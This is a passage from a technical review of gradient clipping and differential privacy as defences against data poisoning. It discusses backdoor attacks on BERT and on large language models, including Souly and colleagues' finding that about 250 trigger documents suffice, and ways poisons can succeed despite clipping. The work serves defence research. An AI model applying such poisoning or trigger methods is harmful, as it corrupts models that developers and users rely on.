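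The limit weakens quickly with less noise. At $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000, so the limit is useless unless the error was already extremely unlikely. Hong and colleagues include settings with too little noise for meaningful privacy, because more noise makes the model less accurate. In those settings, the only way to learn how well clipping works over a whole training run is by experiment.

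## Experiments on clipping against single poisons and flipped labels

In experiments by Hong and colleagues, clipping stopped most single-poison attacks and more than halved the accuracy lost to randomly flipped labels. Other researchers later confirmed that clipping can help without added noise, but in many of their tests it didn't. The evidence that clipping works by shortening the poisons' gradients is much weaker.

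### One correctly labelled poison

Hong and colleagues used the technique that produced the altered fish, in which a poison keeps a correct label but has nearly the same features as the target. They trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrained it for 50 epochs on the same data plus the poison.

The experiment used 100 test samples from one class as targets. For each target, 100 samples from another class served as starting points for poisons. An attack succeeded if any of these poisons made the model misclassify the target in any epoch while lowering the model's accuracy by no more than 5%. Each retraining run contained only one poison, but the attacker had up to 100 tries per target.

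The experiments used clipping thresholds of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.1 without noise. They measured the relative accuracy drop (RAD), which is the accuracy lost divided by the accuracy of the clean, normally trained model.

- On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, a threshold of 0.1 cut the success rate from 46.58% to 9.33%, with a RAD below 0.1.
- On Fashion-MNIST, a threshold of 1 brought the success rate down to 1.33%, with a RAD of 0.04.
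- On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 0.1 cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, with a RAD of 0.48.

Clipping was a weak defence in the CIFAR-10 result, because at a RAD of 0.48 a model that was 70% accurate would fall to about 36%. Hong and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.02 for every threshold, so at a threshold of 0.1 no step could be longer than 0.002, and the model may have learned too slowly. When they added noise at the same threshold, the success rate stayed at about 21% but the RAD improved to 0.15. Noise usually makes a model less accurate, so the RAD of 0.48 may be partly due to chance or to another difference between the runs.

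Some of the success rates are based on fewer than 100 targets. The 46.58% is 34 of 73, and 9.33% matches 7 of 75. Hong and colleagues don't explain the missing targets, but they may have been unable to make suitable poisons for them. Even with fewer targets, the drop on Purchase-100 is far too large to be chance.

The Purchase-100 model is linear, so the most a clipped poison could do is easy to estimate. A record that lists 25 purchased items as ones and everything else as zeros has a feature vector of length 5, and a poison with those features has a gradient of length at most 7.1. Without clipping, at a learning rate of 0.08 and a batch size of 100, one such poison can shift the gap between two logits by up to 0.04 per epoch, or 2 over all of retraining. That is enough to overturn a prediction when the model gives the correct class seven times the probability of the wrong one. Clipping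 at a threshold of 0.1 limits the total shift to at most 0.03, which can change the prediction only if the two classes' probabilities are within about 3% of each other.

Very few targets should be that close, yet about 7 of 75 attacks succeeded. The model might have misclassified some of these targets in at least one epoch without any poison, and the success rate includes such cases. The tests might also have used Adam, which can undo much of the effect of clipping. Hong and colleagues describe plain gradient descent for these tests but Adam for closely related tests on the same model.

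### Protection in the first training or in retraining

Hong and colleagues seem to have clipped gradients in both stages of the tests above, the first training as well as the retraining. They also repeated the Purchase-100 attack with the protection in only one stage. This time they used a threshold of 4 and a little noise, with a multiplier of 0.01:

| First training (clean data) | Retraining (with the poison) | Successful attacks |
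|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% |
| Ordinary | Clipping and noise | 17.81% |
| Clipping and noise | Ordinary | 16.67% |
| Clipping and noise | Clipping and noise | 8.97% |

The second row is closest to the case of a company fine-tuning a normally trained model with clipping. It supports using clipping in retraining, although the noise was not negligible. The model has about 10,000 parameters, so the noise added to each batch had a typical length of about 4, the same length as a single fully clipped gradient.

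In the third row, the training program never clipped the poison's gradient, yet the attack failed about as often as in the second, so the protection must have come from the starting model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a model trained with clipping and noise is more confident near its decision boundary, so a poison has to push it further. They base this on a toy data set of 1,000 two-dimensional points.

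Another possible explanation is that such a model fits the clean data less closely. The clean gradients would then be larger when retraining began and would offset more of the poison's gradient. *Inference and Interference* (2023) provides some support for this, since it found larger gradient norms in models trained with clipping than in normally trained ones. Nobody seems to have compared the two explanations on the shopping records.

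### Did clipping shorten the poison's gradient?

For one Purchase-100 target, Hong and colleagues found that the magnitude ratio averaged 7.46 in a retraining run where the attack succeeded and 1.14 in a protected run where it failed. They take this as evidence that the defence made the poison's gradient more like the clean ones.

However, the protected run used a clipping threshold of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.1, and Hong and colleagues don't state whether they measured the gradients before or after adding the noise. The noise would have had a length of about 40, ten times the maximum length of a clipped gradient. If each measured gradient included noise of that size, all of them would have been about equally long, and the ratio would have been close to 1 regardless of the effect of clipping.

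The angles are some evidence that the measurements included the noise. The standard deviation of the cosine similarity fell from 0.073 in the unprotected run to 0.01 in the protected one. The cosine between two random vectors with $n$ entries varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 parameters. The match might be a coincidence, because a steadier training run could also have a steadier cosine. The inference also depends on how the clean gradients were averaged, since independent noise would mostly cancel in an average over thousands of samples.

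Clipping alone probably could not have caused the whole drop. If the records contain only zeros and ones, no feature vector is longer than 10 and no gradient is longer than about 14. Clipping at a threshold of 4 would therefore shorten the poison's gradient by a factor of 3.5 at most, which would reduce a ratio of 7.46 to about 2.1 if the clean average stayed the same. The rest of the drop would have to come from the noise, longer clean gradients or other differences between the two runs.

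### Flipped labels

For the label-flipping tests, Hong and colleagues trained the linear model that tells dresses from coats from scratch for 40 epochs. In the largest attack, they added 4,320 images with flipped labels to 10,800 clean ones, a ratio of 40%. The relative accuracy drop (RAD) was 0.028 with ordinary training and 0.011 with a clipping threshold of 4 and no noise. If the clean model classifies 95% of the 2,000 test images correctly, the poisons caused about 53 extra errors without clipping and 21 with it.

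Thresholds of 1 and 0.1 did no better than 4. Adding noise at a threshold of 4 made the RAD worse, so the benefit here came from clipping alone.

Flipped labels are a favourable case for clipping because the model never learned most of them. Throughout training, it classified more than 80% of the clean images correctly, but its predictions matched fewer than 30% of the flipped labels. The poisons' residuals therefore stayed large, and their gradients stayed long enough that clipping could shorten them a lot.

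The measured magnitude ratio hardly reflects this. It fell only from 2.527 to 2.221 with clipping, and the ratio without clipping probably reflects mostly the sizes of the two groups. The accuracy results are better evidence than the gradient measurements that clipping helped. These results come from training from scratch, where clean gradients start out large, so they don't directly test the larger contrast expected in retraining.

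### Clipping without privacy, and privacy without clipping

DP-SGD combines clipping with noise, so a successful defence could be due to either. Oprea and Jagielski (2021) tested them separately in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?* They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. For each attack, they added five copies of one test image to the training data with the wrong label.

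They judge a defence by two measures. The first, vulnerability, uses the cross-entropy loss on the target image:

$$V = \frac{L_{\text{defended, poisoned}} - L_{\text{ordinary, clean}}}{L_{\text{ordinary, poisoned}} - L_{\text{ordinary, clean}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the defence completely cancelled the attack, and 1 means that the model was as vulnerable as with no defence. A value above 1 means that the target's loss was higher than with no defence. For example, if poisoning raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.5 in ordinary training but only to 0.2 in defended training, the vulnerability is 0.25.

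The second measure, "friendly fire", covers the harm a defence does to other samples. It is the probability that the defence raises the loss on a given sample by more than a chosen threshold. Oprea and Jagielski used a threshold of 0.1 for the private method and 0.01 for clipping, and measured friendly fire on models trained without poisons.

Their private method was objective perturbation, which adds a random term to the loss function before the program minimises it and involves no clipping. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. The table gives the medians for MNIST:

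| Method | Accuracy | Median vulnerability | Median friendly fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, $\varepsilon = 2$ | 97.2% | 9.23 | 0.19 |
| Privacy, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 94.9% | 16.52 | 0.28 |
| Privacy, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 91.4% | 27.28 | 0.37 |
| Clipping, $C = 0.4$ | 95.3% | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Clipping, $C = 0.2$ | 94.7% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Clipping, $C = 0.1$ | 93.0% | 1.95 | 0 |
| Clipping, $C = 0.05$ | 88.0% | 5.67 | 0 |

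Privacy without clipping made the models more vulnerable to poisoning, and stronger privacy increased that vulnerability further. The same happened on a small synthetic data set, where median vulnerability rose from 1.16 to 4.32 as $\varepsilon$ fell from 2 to 0.5. The images most affected by poisoning also tended to be those that the private models most often misclassified. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that the protection Hong and colleagues observed probably came from clipping rather than privacy.

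Their results for clipping are mixed, though. Clipping gave a lower loss on the target than ordinary training for 9 of 20 targets (45%) at a threshold of 0.1, 12 (60%) at 0.2 and 10 (50%) at 0.4. If clipping were equally likely to help or hurt, it would help at least 12 of 20 targets about a quarter of the time. The median vulnerability at 0.2 was more encouraging, at 0.24, which means clipping removed about three-quarters of the damage. But for a quarter of the targets at that threshold, the vulnerability was above 2.

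An attack can fail even when the vulnerability is high. Suppose poisoning raises the target's loss from 0.010 to 0.012 in ordinary training, and the loss with clipping is 0.030. The vulnerability is 10, but the model trained with clipping still gives the correct label a probability of 97%. Hong and colleagues counted only misclassified targets, which may be one reason clipping looks better in their tests.

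The poor result at 0.05 probably comes from clipping the gradients of clean images. Oprea and Jagielski scaled every image to length 1, so in this model a gradient's length is roughly one minus the probability the model assigns to the label. A threshold of 0.05 therefore shortens the gradient of every sample whose label has a probability below 95%. The model then fits the clean data less closely, and that alone can raise the loss on the target.

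Jagielski and colleagues also found evidence that clipping works without noise. They audited private training by poisoning the data and checking how reliably an observer could tell models trained with the poisons from models trained without them. With clipping and no noise, an ordinary backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST showed a difference equivalent to an $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.11, which means they could show only that the poisons changed the probability of some outcome by a factor of about 1.12. They then designed poisons to withstand clipping.

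### Backdoors in image and text classifiers

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested DP-SGD in a setting closer to retraining. They used CIFAR-10 images to train a new classifier on top of a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they put patches on 10% of the images in one class and set $\varepsilon$ to 2, the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time, and the model was 88.67% accurate.

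The experiments varied the clipping threshold only while the noise multiplier was fixed at 5.6. DP-SGD's noise is proportional to the threshold, so every change in the threshold also changed the noise. Lower thresholds sometimes increased the attack's success and sometimes reduced it, depending on the optimizer and the learning rate. These results support DP-SGD as a whole but don't show how much clipping contributed.

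Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested clipping alone in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*. One of their models was BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify text. The three data sets were film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) and short questions (TREC). Fewer than 0.5% of the training samples were poisons, each with a trigger phrase and a false label.

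They measured the attack's success as the share of triggered test texts that the model put in the attacker's class, minus the share of the same texts that it put there without the trigger. This subtraction removes ordinary errors, which Hong and colleagues' success rate does not, and it explains the slightly negative values. Each cell gives accuracy and then attack success, in percent:

| Clipping threshold | IMDb | DBPedia | TREC |
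|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.2 / 90.7 | 95.6 / 75.1 | 95.8 / 100 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 87.4 / 50.1 | 99.3 / 99.4 | 96.4 / 100 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 84.8 / −0.9 | 99.2 / −0.2 | 95.4 / 100 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 80.8 / 2.9 | 99.0 / −0.1 | 92.8 / 95.0 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 50.3 / −1.4 | 98.8 / −0.2 | 62.0 / 16.0 |

On DBPedia, a threshold of $10^{-5}$ eliminated the backdoor without reducing accuracy. On IMDb, it reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. On TREC, clipping failed until the threshold was so low that the model performed poorly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the trigger is harder to suppress on TREC because its questions average only 11 words, so the trigger makes up more of each text.

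Adding noise to clipping helped when the clipping threshold was too high to stop the attack by itself. On DBPedia with a threshold of $10^{-3}$, the attack's success rate was 99.4% with clipping only, 99.2% with noise only and 44.5% with both. But clipping alone at a threshold of $10^{-5}$ reduced the success rate more than that combination did.

The thresholds are surprisingly low. Under plain gradient descent with an ordinary learning rate, a threshold of $10^{-5}$ would almost stop training, so the program probably rescaled its updates as Adam does. Adam normally cancels a uniform reduction in gradient size because it divides by a running average of that size, but it adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the divisor. A gradient of length $10^{-5}$ spread over 109 million parameters has entries of about $10^{-9}$. These are smaller than the constant, so Adam no longer compensates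 fully and its steps shrink.

If this is what happened, slower learning may partly explain the sudden drop in attack success between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$, along with the poisons' smaller share of the update. The training times fit this explanation. At a threshold of $10^{-6}$, BERT needed 12 epochs on DBPedia instead of 2, and 32 on TREC instead of 3. Xu and colleagues also ended training when the model stopped improving, possibly before it had learned the trigger.

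They tried a second type of attack on smaller models, using trigger words chosen because they already misled a trained model. On DBPedia, their convolutional network resisted the first attack at a clipping threshold of $10^{-5}$, but the second attack still succeeded 98.6% of the time at that threshold and failed only at $10^{-7}$. This is expected if the trigger words already push the model toward the attacker's label, because the poison's residual is then smaller and clipping has less to remove.

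### Fine-tuned language models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test per-sample clipping on its own as a defence against crafted poisons in a fine-tuned language model. Zhao and colleagues compute a gradient for each sample, but they use it to filter out poisons rather than to limit their effect. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, clip without noise while fine-tuning language models, but they test random wrong labels and estimate gradients from changes in the loss. The closest case is therefore still the experiment by Xu and colleagues on BERT, a small model that they trained to choose among at most 14 labels, not to write text.

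## How poisons can succeed despite clipping

Clipping limits how far one poison can move the model in one step. An attacker can make up for this by adding more poisons, or by pushing the model in a direction that the clean samples' gradients barely oppose. With enough poisons, an attacker can also make the model fit the poisons better than the clean samples. The clean samples then have the longer gradients, so clipping shortens their gradients instead.

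### Adding more poisons

Suppose a batch contains 90 clean samples and 10 poisons. Each clean gradient has a length of 0.05, but they partly cancel, so their sum has a length of 0.9. Clipping has shortened each poison's gradient to 0.05 as well, but the poison gradients all point the same way, perpendicular to the clean sum, so they add up to 0.5. The tilt is $\arctan(0.5/0.9)$, or 29 degrees, compared with 3 degrees for the single clipped poison in the earlier example.

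Each poison adds 0.05 to the update and each clean sample adds 0.01, so one poison counts as much as five clean samples. As before, lowering the threshold further would not reduce the tilt. Clipping still helps a great deal, because the tilt would be 85 degrees if the poison gradients had kept their length of 0.95.

In tests on the Purchase-100 shopping records, Hong and colleagues let the attacker use several poisons per target. With clipping alone, the attack succeeded on at least 94.67% of targets at every threshold. A successful attack needed more poisons as the threshold fell, from an average of 1.08 at a threshold of 8 to 5.43 at 0.1, with a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of only 0.011. Thresholds below 0.1 gave no further benefit.

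The figure of 1.08 is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. It implies that nearly all the successful attacks needed just one poison, but in the single-poison tests, fewer than half of the attacks on an unprotected model succeeded. In a separate test without any protection, the attacker needed 1.79 poisons on average, which is a more plausible baseline. Clipping at 0.1 roughly tripled that number.

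Hong and colleagues attribute the high success rate to each batch containing several poisons. But if five poisons are scattered at random among 10,000 records in batches of 100, all five land in different batches about 90% of the time, so their effects must have added up mostly over successive training steps.

Under plain gradient descent, even 5.43 poisons would not have been enough. At a threshold of 0.1, one poison can shift the gap between two logits by about 0.03 over all of retraining, so 5.43 poisons can shift it by about 0.15. That changes a prediction only if the correct class is less than about 1.2 times as probable as the wrong one, which can't be true of 94% of targets. The tests probably used Adam, which largely cancels the effect of shortening all gradients by the same factor. Adam would also explain why thresholds below 0.1 made no difference. If the tests did use Adam, an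 attacker facing clipping under plain gradient descent could need many more poisons than these tests suggest.

### How many poisons can hold a model in a bad state

Training settles only where the gradients balance. Let $\lambda$ be the fraction of the training data that is poisoned, and let $\bar g_c$ and $\bar g_p$ be the average clean and poison gradients at some set of parameters. The model can stay at those parameters only if

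$$(1-\lambda)\,\bar g_c + \lambda\,\bar g_p = 0.$$

The poison fraction times the poisons' average pull must equal the clean fraction times the clean samples' average pull, in the opposite direction. With per-sample clipping, the poisons' average pull is at most $C$, so the attacker needs at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \ge \frac{\|\bar g_c\|}{C}$$

poisons per clean sample, where $\bar g_c$ is now the average of the clipped clean gradients.

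In the earlier regression example, which has 99 clean samples with the value 0, one extreme poison can hold the estimate at 10 without clipping. With clipping at 1, each clean sample pulls the estimate back with a force of 1, so holding it there takes at least 99 poisons. Holding the estimate at 0.05 takes only five, because each clean gradient is only 0.05 that close to the clean optimum. An attacker can therefore still make small changes to a model with few poisons after clipping, but needs many more for large changes.

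In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) use the balance condition to work out when poisoning can produce a given model. They find that least-squares regression without clipping has no minimum number of poisons, because a single extreme sample can supply any gradient. Logistic regression has a minimum even without clipping.

To derive it, they take the dot product of the balance condition with the model's weights $w$. Let $t$ be a sample's score, positive if the model classifies the sample correctly and negative if not. The sample's gradient then contributes

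$$w \cdot g = \frac{-t}{1+e^{t}}.$$

Misclassified clean samples make this positive, which means that they push the weights to shrink. The poisons have to push the weights to grow, but none can contribute less than about −0.28. A poison reaches that limit at a score of 1.28, when the model gives its label a probability of 0.78. At higher scores the model already fits the poison too well for it to push much. The attacker therefore needs at least

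$$\tau = \frac{w \cdot \bar g_c}{0.28}$$

poisons per clean sample, or no minimum number if $w \cdot \bar g_c$ is negative. Below $\tau$, no set of poisons can make training settle at $w$, however the attacker constructs them.

Suppose every clean sample has a score of either 2 or −2. The minimum then depends on how many of them the attacker wants the model to misclassify:

| Clean samples misclassified | Minimum poisons per 100 clean samples |
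|---|---|
| 10% | None |
| 20% | 58 |
| 50% | 274 |
| 100% | 633 |

In the first row, an attacker who uses very few poisons must give them extremely large inputs, which produce very long gradients. Clipping shortens these gradients, so the attacker would again need some minimum number of poisons.

Lu and colleagues tested the threshold by choosing a damaged model in advance and searching for poisons that would balance the clean gradients at its parameters. They then trained a new model from scratch on the clean data and the poisons. The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points, with the number of poisons as a percentage of the number of clean samples:

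| Model and data | 3% poisons | 10% poisons | 100% poisons | Damaged model | Threshold $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 115% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 98% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 129% |

Most of the damage occurred far below the threshold. With 3% poisons, the ResNet-18 lost nearly two-thirds as much accuracy as the attacker's target model. An attacker has to meet the threshold to reach one exact set of parameters, but can stay well below it if the goal is only to make the model worse.

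Many of these poisons had pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues kept the values within that range, logistic regression with 10% poisons lost 26.8 points of accuracy instead of 63.8. Larger inputs usually produce larger gradients, so per-sample clipping might also have weakened these poisons, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Why the number of poisons matters more than their share

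A backdoored model can behave normally on everything except the trigger. The average clean gradient is then close to zero, so the balance condition allows a tiny fraction of poisons to keep the backdoor in place.

Souly and colleagues found this pattern in language models. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. This held even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

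Their experiments on trained models are closer to retraining. In the fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described earlier, increasing the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisons the attacker needed. They also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from three points in its original training, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. About four batches containing only poisons were enough from each starting point, regardless of how much clean text the model had already been trained on.

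The limit on a clipped gradient fits this pattern. If training uses each of $N_p$ poisons once, their direct contributions under plain gradient descent add up to at most $\eta C N_p / B$, regardless of the number of clean samples. Clean samples could reduce the poisons' effect only through updates that counteract it, and they do so only weakly because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened.

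Clipping each document's gradient would probably multiply the number of poisoned documents needed by some factor, without making that number grow with the training set. If the factor were five, the attacker would need 1,250 documents, still less than 0.001% of the largest model's training text.

The attack on Pythia needed more poisons in total when Souly and colleagues put more of them in each batch. They suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the new behaviour. If so, ordinary shuffling would help the attacker, because it spreads a small number of poisons over many batches.

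### Short gradients in directions where clean data vary little

An attacker who can't add more poisons can make each clipped gradient more effective by choosing its direction. Jagielski and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor was weak under clipping, so they designed poisons that move the model in a direction in which clean data vary least. A shift of 0.1 is hard to detect if the model's weight in that direction normally differs between training runs by about 1, but it is five times the usual variation if the weight normally differs by only 0.02.

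The table shows the poisons' effect, measured by how reliably an observer could tell poisoned models from clean ones and expressed as an $\varepsilon$ per poison. The model was a small neural network trained to tell T-shirts from trousers in Fashion-MNIST, with clipping but no noise. The highest $\varepsilon$ the experiment could detect was 4.54.

| Starting parameters | $C = 0.5$ | $C = 1$ | $C = 2$ |
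|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in every run | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Random, half the usual variance | 0.29 | 0.95 | 2.36 |
| Random, usual variance | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Random, twice the usual variance | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

With random starting parameters, these poisons also weakened as the threshold fell. At the usual variance, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.79 means one poison changed the probability of some outcome by a factor of at least 2.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the factor was 1.1. The poisons kept their full effect under clipping only when every run started from the same parameters.

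Retraining resembles that case because it starts from one particular trained model. However, a detectable change isn't necessarily harmful. When all runs start from the same point, the finished models differ so little that an observer can notice even a tiny shift. Jagielski and colleagues didn't count misclassified images, so their results show that poisons can have a detectable effect despite clipping, but not that an attacker could use it to do much harm.

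Gradient matching, the attack on correctly labelled images, also depends more on the gradient's direction than on its length. When Geiping and colleagues made their poisons match the target gradient's length as well as its direction, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. If these poisons have gradients no longer than those of clean images, clipping can't reduce their share of the update.

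Geiping and colleagues tested a defence based on DP-SGD against gradient matching, but they clipped each batch's averaged gradient, which leaves each sample's share of that gradient unchanged. They kept the clipping threshold at 1 and varied only the noise. To bring the attack's success rate below 15%, they had to add so much noise that the model's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. Their results therefore show the effect of noise but not how well gradient matching would work against per-sample clipping.

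### When the model fits the poisons better than the clean data

In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, clipping made the damage worse. They used an attack named after Jacob Steinhardt, one of its designers, on the linear model that tells dresses from coats. With 4,320 poisons and 10,800 clean images, the RAD was 0.178 without clipping and 0.217 with a clipping threshold of 2. If the clean model classifies 95% of the 2,000 test images correctly, the poisons caused about 338 extra errors without clipping and 412 with it. Thresholds of 4 and 8 didn't reduce the damage either.

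The poisons were copies of only three images, with 3,970 copies of one coat and 350 copies of two dresses. Throughout training, the model classified more than 90% of the poisons as labelled but fewer than 80% of the clean images. By contrast, it never learned most of the randomly flipped labels. Hong and colleagues conclude that the model first finds a boundary that separates the few repeated images, and that training on the clean images then shifts it only slightly.

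Clipping can help poisons when their gradients are shorter than those of the clean images opposing them, the reverse of the usual case. Suppose 4,000 poisons, each with a gradient of length 1, balance 500 misclassified clean images, each with a gradient of length 8. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 2 leaves the poisons' total pull at 4,000 but cuts the clean images' pull from 4,000 to 1,000. The model then moves further toward the poisons until the two sides balance again.

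Hong and colleagues also report the magnitude ratio, which they define as the length of the poison gradient divided by that of the clean one. It rose from 2.497 without clipping to 3.645 with a threshold of 4, so the poison gradients became longer relative to the clean ones. They take the rise to mean that clipping made the poison gradients smaller and so reduced the poisons' influence. But the poison gradients could have shrunk only if the clean gradients shrank by a larger proportion, and then the poisons' relative influence would have grown.

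The ratio is weak evidence because it probably reflects the sizes of the two groups more than the individual gradients. The accuracy figures and the model's good fit to the poisons are better evidence that clipping affected the clean images more than the poisons.

Hong and colleagues call this attack unrealistic. It requires two poisons for every five clean images, and a simple search for duplicates would find 3,970 copies of one coat image. They used it only against a linear model, which has one straight boundary to adjust. A large neural network could fit three repeated images with much less effect on how it classifies other images.

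### Adding noise or a filter

Adding noise can stop attacks that clipping alone doesn't, but it often greatly reduces the model's accuracy. In the multi-poison tests on Purchase-100, Hong and colleagues combined a clipping threshold of 4 with a noise multiplier of 0.4. The attack's success rate on the linear model fell to 7.14%, and the successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy (a RAD of 0.748). For a neural network on the same records, a noise multiplier of 1 stopped every attack, with a RAD of 0.612.

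A little noise may be enough to help in retraining. When Hong and colleagues protected only the retraining of the linear model, with a clipping threshold of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.01, the success rate of multi-poison attacks fell from 100% to 61.64%, and the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.79 to 2.47. They did not repeat this test with clipping alone, so it isn't clear how much the noise contributed.

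DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise throughout training, but the clean gradients shrink as the model learns, so by the end the noise can overwhelm them. Hong and colleagues propose adjusting the noise based on the average gradient length in the previous epoch. An attacker would have to control much of the data to change that average, but the adjustment requires extra computation and loses the formal privacy guarantee.

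A filter such as EPIC or GradSentry reduces the number of poisons, which clipping does not change. If a filter removed nine of the ten poisons in the first example, the tilt would fall from 29 degrees to 3. Clipping would still limit the gradient of the remaining poison.

Filters also fail against some attacks. Lu and colleagues tried Sever, which finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the samples that stand out along it. They set it to remove as many samples as there were poisons. For logistic regression with 3% poisons, Sever reduced the drop in accuracy from 22.8 to 12.8 points. With 10% poisons, it reduced the drop only from 63.8 to 59.8 points, perhaps because so many poisons no longer stand out.

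Geiping and colleagues tested a filter that detects outliers in a network's features. Poisons made up 40% of the class they attacked. The filter removed 500 images from that class, and 248 of them were poisons. Removing 500 images at random would have caught about 200.

### What formal guarantees cover

Experiments can only test known attacks. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a limit that holds for every attack, including those by an attacker who knows all the training data and the algorithm but not the random noise. Let $J$ be the attacker's expected cost, a non-negative number that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. If training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private and the attacker adds, changes or deletes at most $k$ samples, then

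$$J_{\text{poisoned}} \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J_{\text{clean}}.$$

To reduce the cost by a factor of $\rho$, the attacker must therefore tamper with at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln \rho$ samples. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the cost takes at least seven samples, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24. At $\varepsilon = 1.26$, the value in the earlier example from Abadi and colleagues, one sample could be enough to halve the cost, and two could be enough to cut it to a tenth.

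The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the probability of an error that the attacker wants to cause. If a clean model has a 1% chance of making the error and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, ten poisons can raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With 47 poisons, the limit exceeds 100% and so no longer rules anything out. To keep the limit under 2% against 250 poisons, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.003. For DP-SGD, the limit also needs a small correction for $\delta$, and this correction grows with the number of poisons.

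These limits depend on the noise. Clipping without noise has no finite $\varepsilon$, so the theorem provides no guarantee for it, even where it works well in experiments. The theorem also compares the poisoned model only with a clean one trained by the same private method. Noise may already have made the clean model inaccurate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good model.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two private training methods, one that adds noise to the loss function and one that adds it to the finished model. They did not test DP-SGD. The attacks succeeded with enough poisons, but they did less damage than the theorem allows. Either the methods are safer than the theorem guarantees, or stronger attacks exist.

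Deep Partition Aggregation, which Lu and colleagues also tested, offers a guarantee for individual predictions. It divides the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. Each poison is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the winning label leads by enough votes, a given number of poisons cannot change the result.

With 1,200 parts and 0.8% poisons, this method could guarantee its predictions for about 47% of MNIST test images. For a convolutional network, it reduced the accuracy lost to Lu and colleagues' attack from 2.8 to 1.7 points. But without any poisons, it lowered the network's accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5%, a larger drop than the attack caused on the undefended network.

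Clipping can also support a guarantee without added noise. If at most $n$ samples in a batch are poisons, their direct contribution to the step is at most $\eta n C / B$, whatever they contain. A program can use this bound to calculate a range that must contain each parameter after the first step. It then calculates how much the clean gradients could vary within those ranges, and repeats this for every later step. If every model within the final ranges classifies an input correctly, no attack within the assumed limit can change that prediction. The ranges tend to widen with each step, so this approach suits a short retraining of a small model much better than the long training of a large one.

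## Clean samples that clipping also suppresses, and the choice of threshold

Clipping shortens every long gradient, whatever its cause, so a threshold low enough to limit poisoned samples usually also limits clean samples that are rare, hard or ambiguous.

### Rare and hard samples

Suppose a batch contains 94 ordinary clean samples with gradients of length 0.05, five unusual clean samples with gradients of length 0.8, and one poison with a gradient of length 0.95. The table gives each group's share of the summed gradient length, in percent:

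| Threshold | 94 ordinary samples | 5 unusual samples | 1 poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 41.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 61.0 | 32.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 79.7 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 or lower | 94.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.05, clipping cuts the shares of both the poisoned samples and the unusual clean samples by about nine-tenths. No threshold separates the two groups, because their gradients are almost equally long.

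Clipping a sample's gradient doesn't always stop the model from learning that sample. If no other sample opposes it, its gradient stays large until the model fits it, so clipping mainly delays learning. The harm lasts when an unusual sample resembles common samples that have a different label, like a dress that looks like a coat. Training then settles where the two groups' gradients balance, and clipping shifts that balance toward the larger group. Oprea and Jagielski warn that a defence that ignores high-loss samples may preserve the model's overall accuracy but do damage where training data are sparse.

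Few researchers have measured how clipping affects small groups when no privacy noise is added. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of 8s in the MNIST digits from 5,851 to 500, so that a batch of 256 images contained only two or three. Ordinary training still classified 97% of test 8s correctly. With per-sample clipping and no noise, this fell to 93%, which more than doubled the error rate. With both clipping and noise, it fell to 77%, while accuracy on the well-represented digits dropped only from 99% to 98%.

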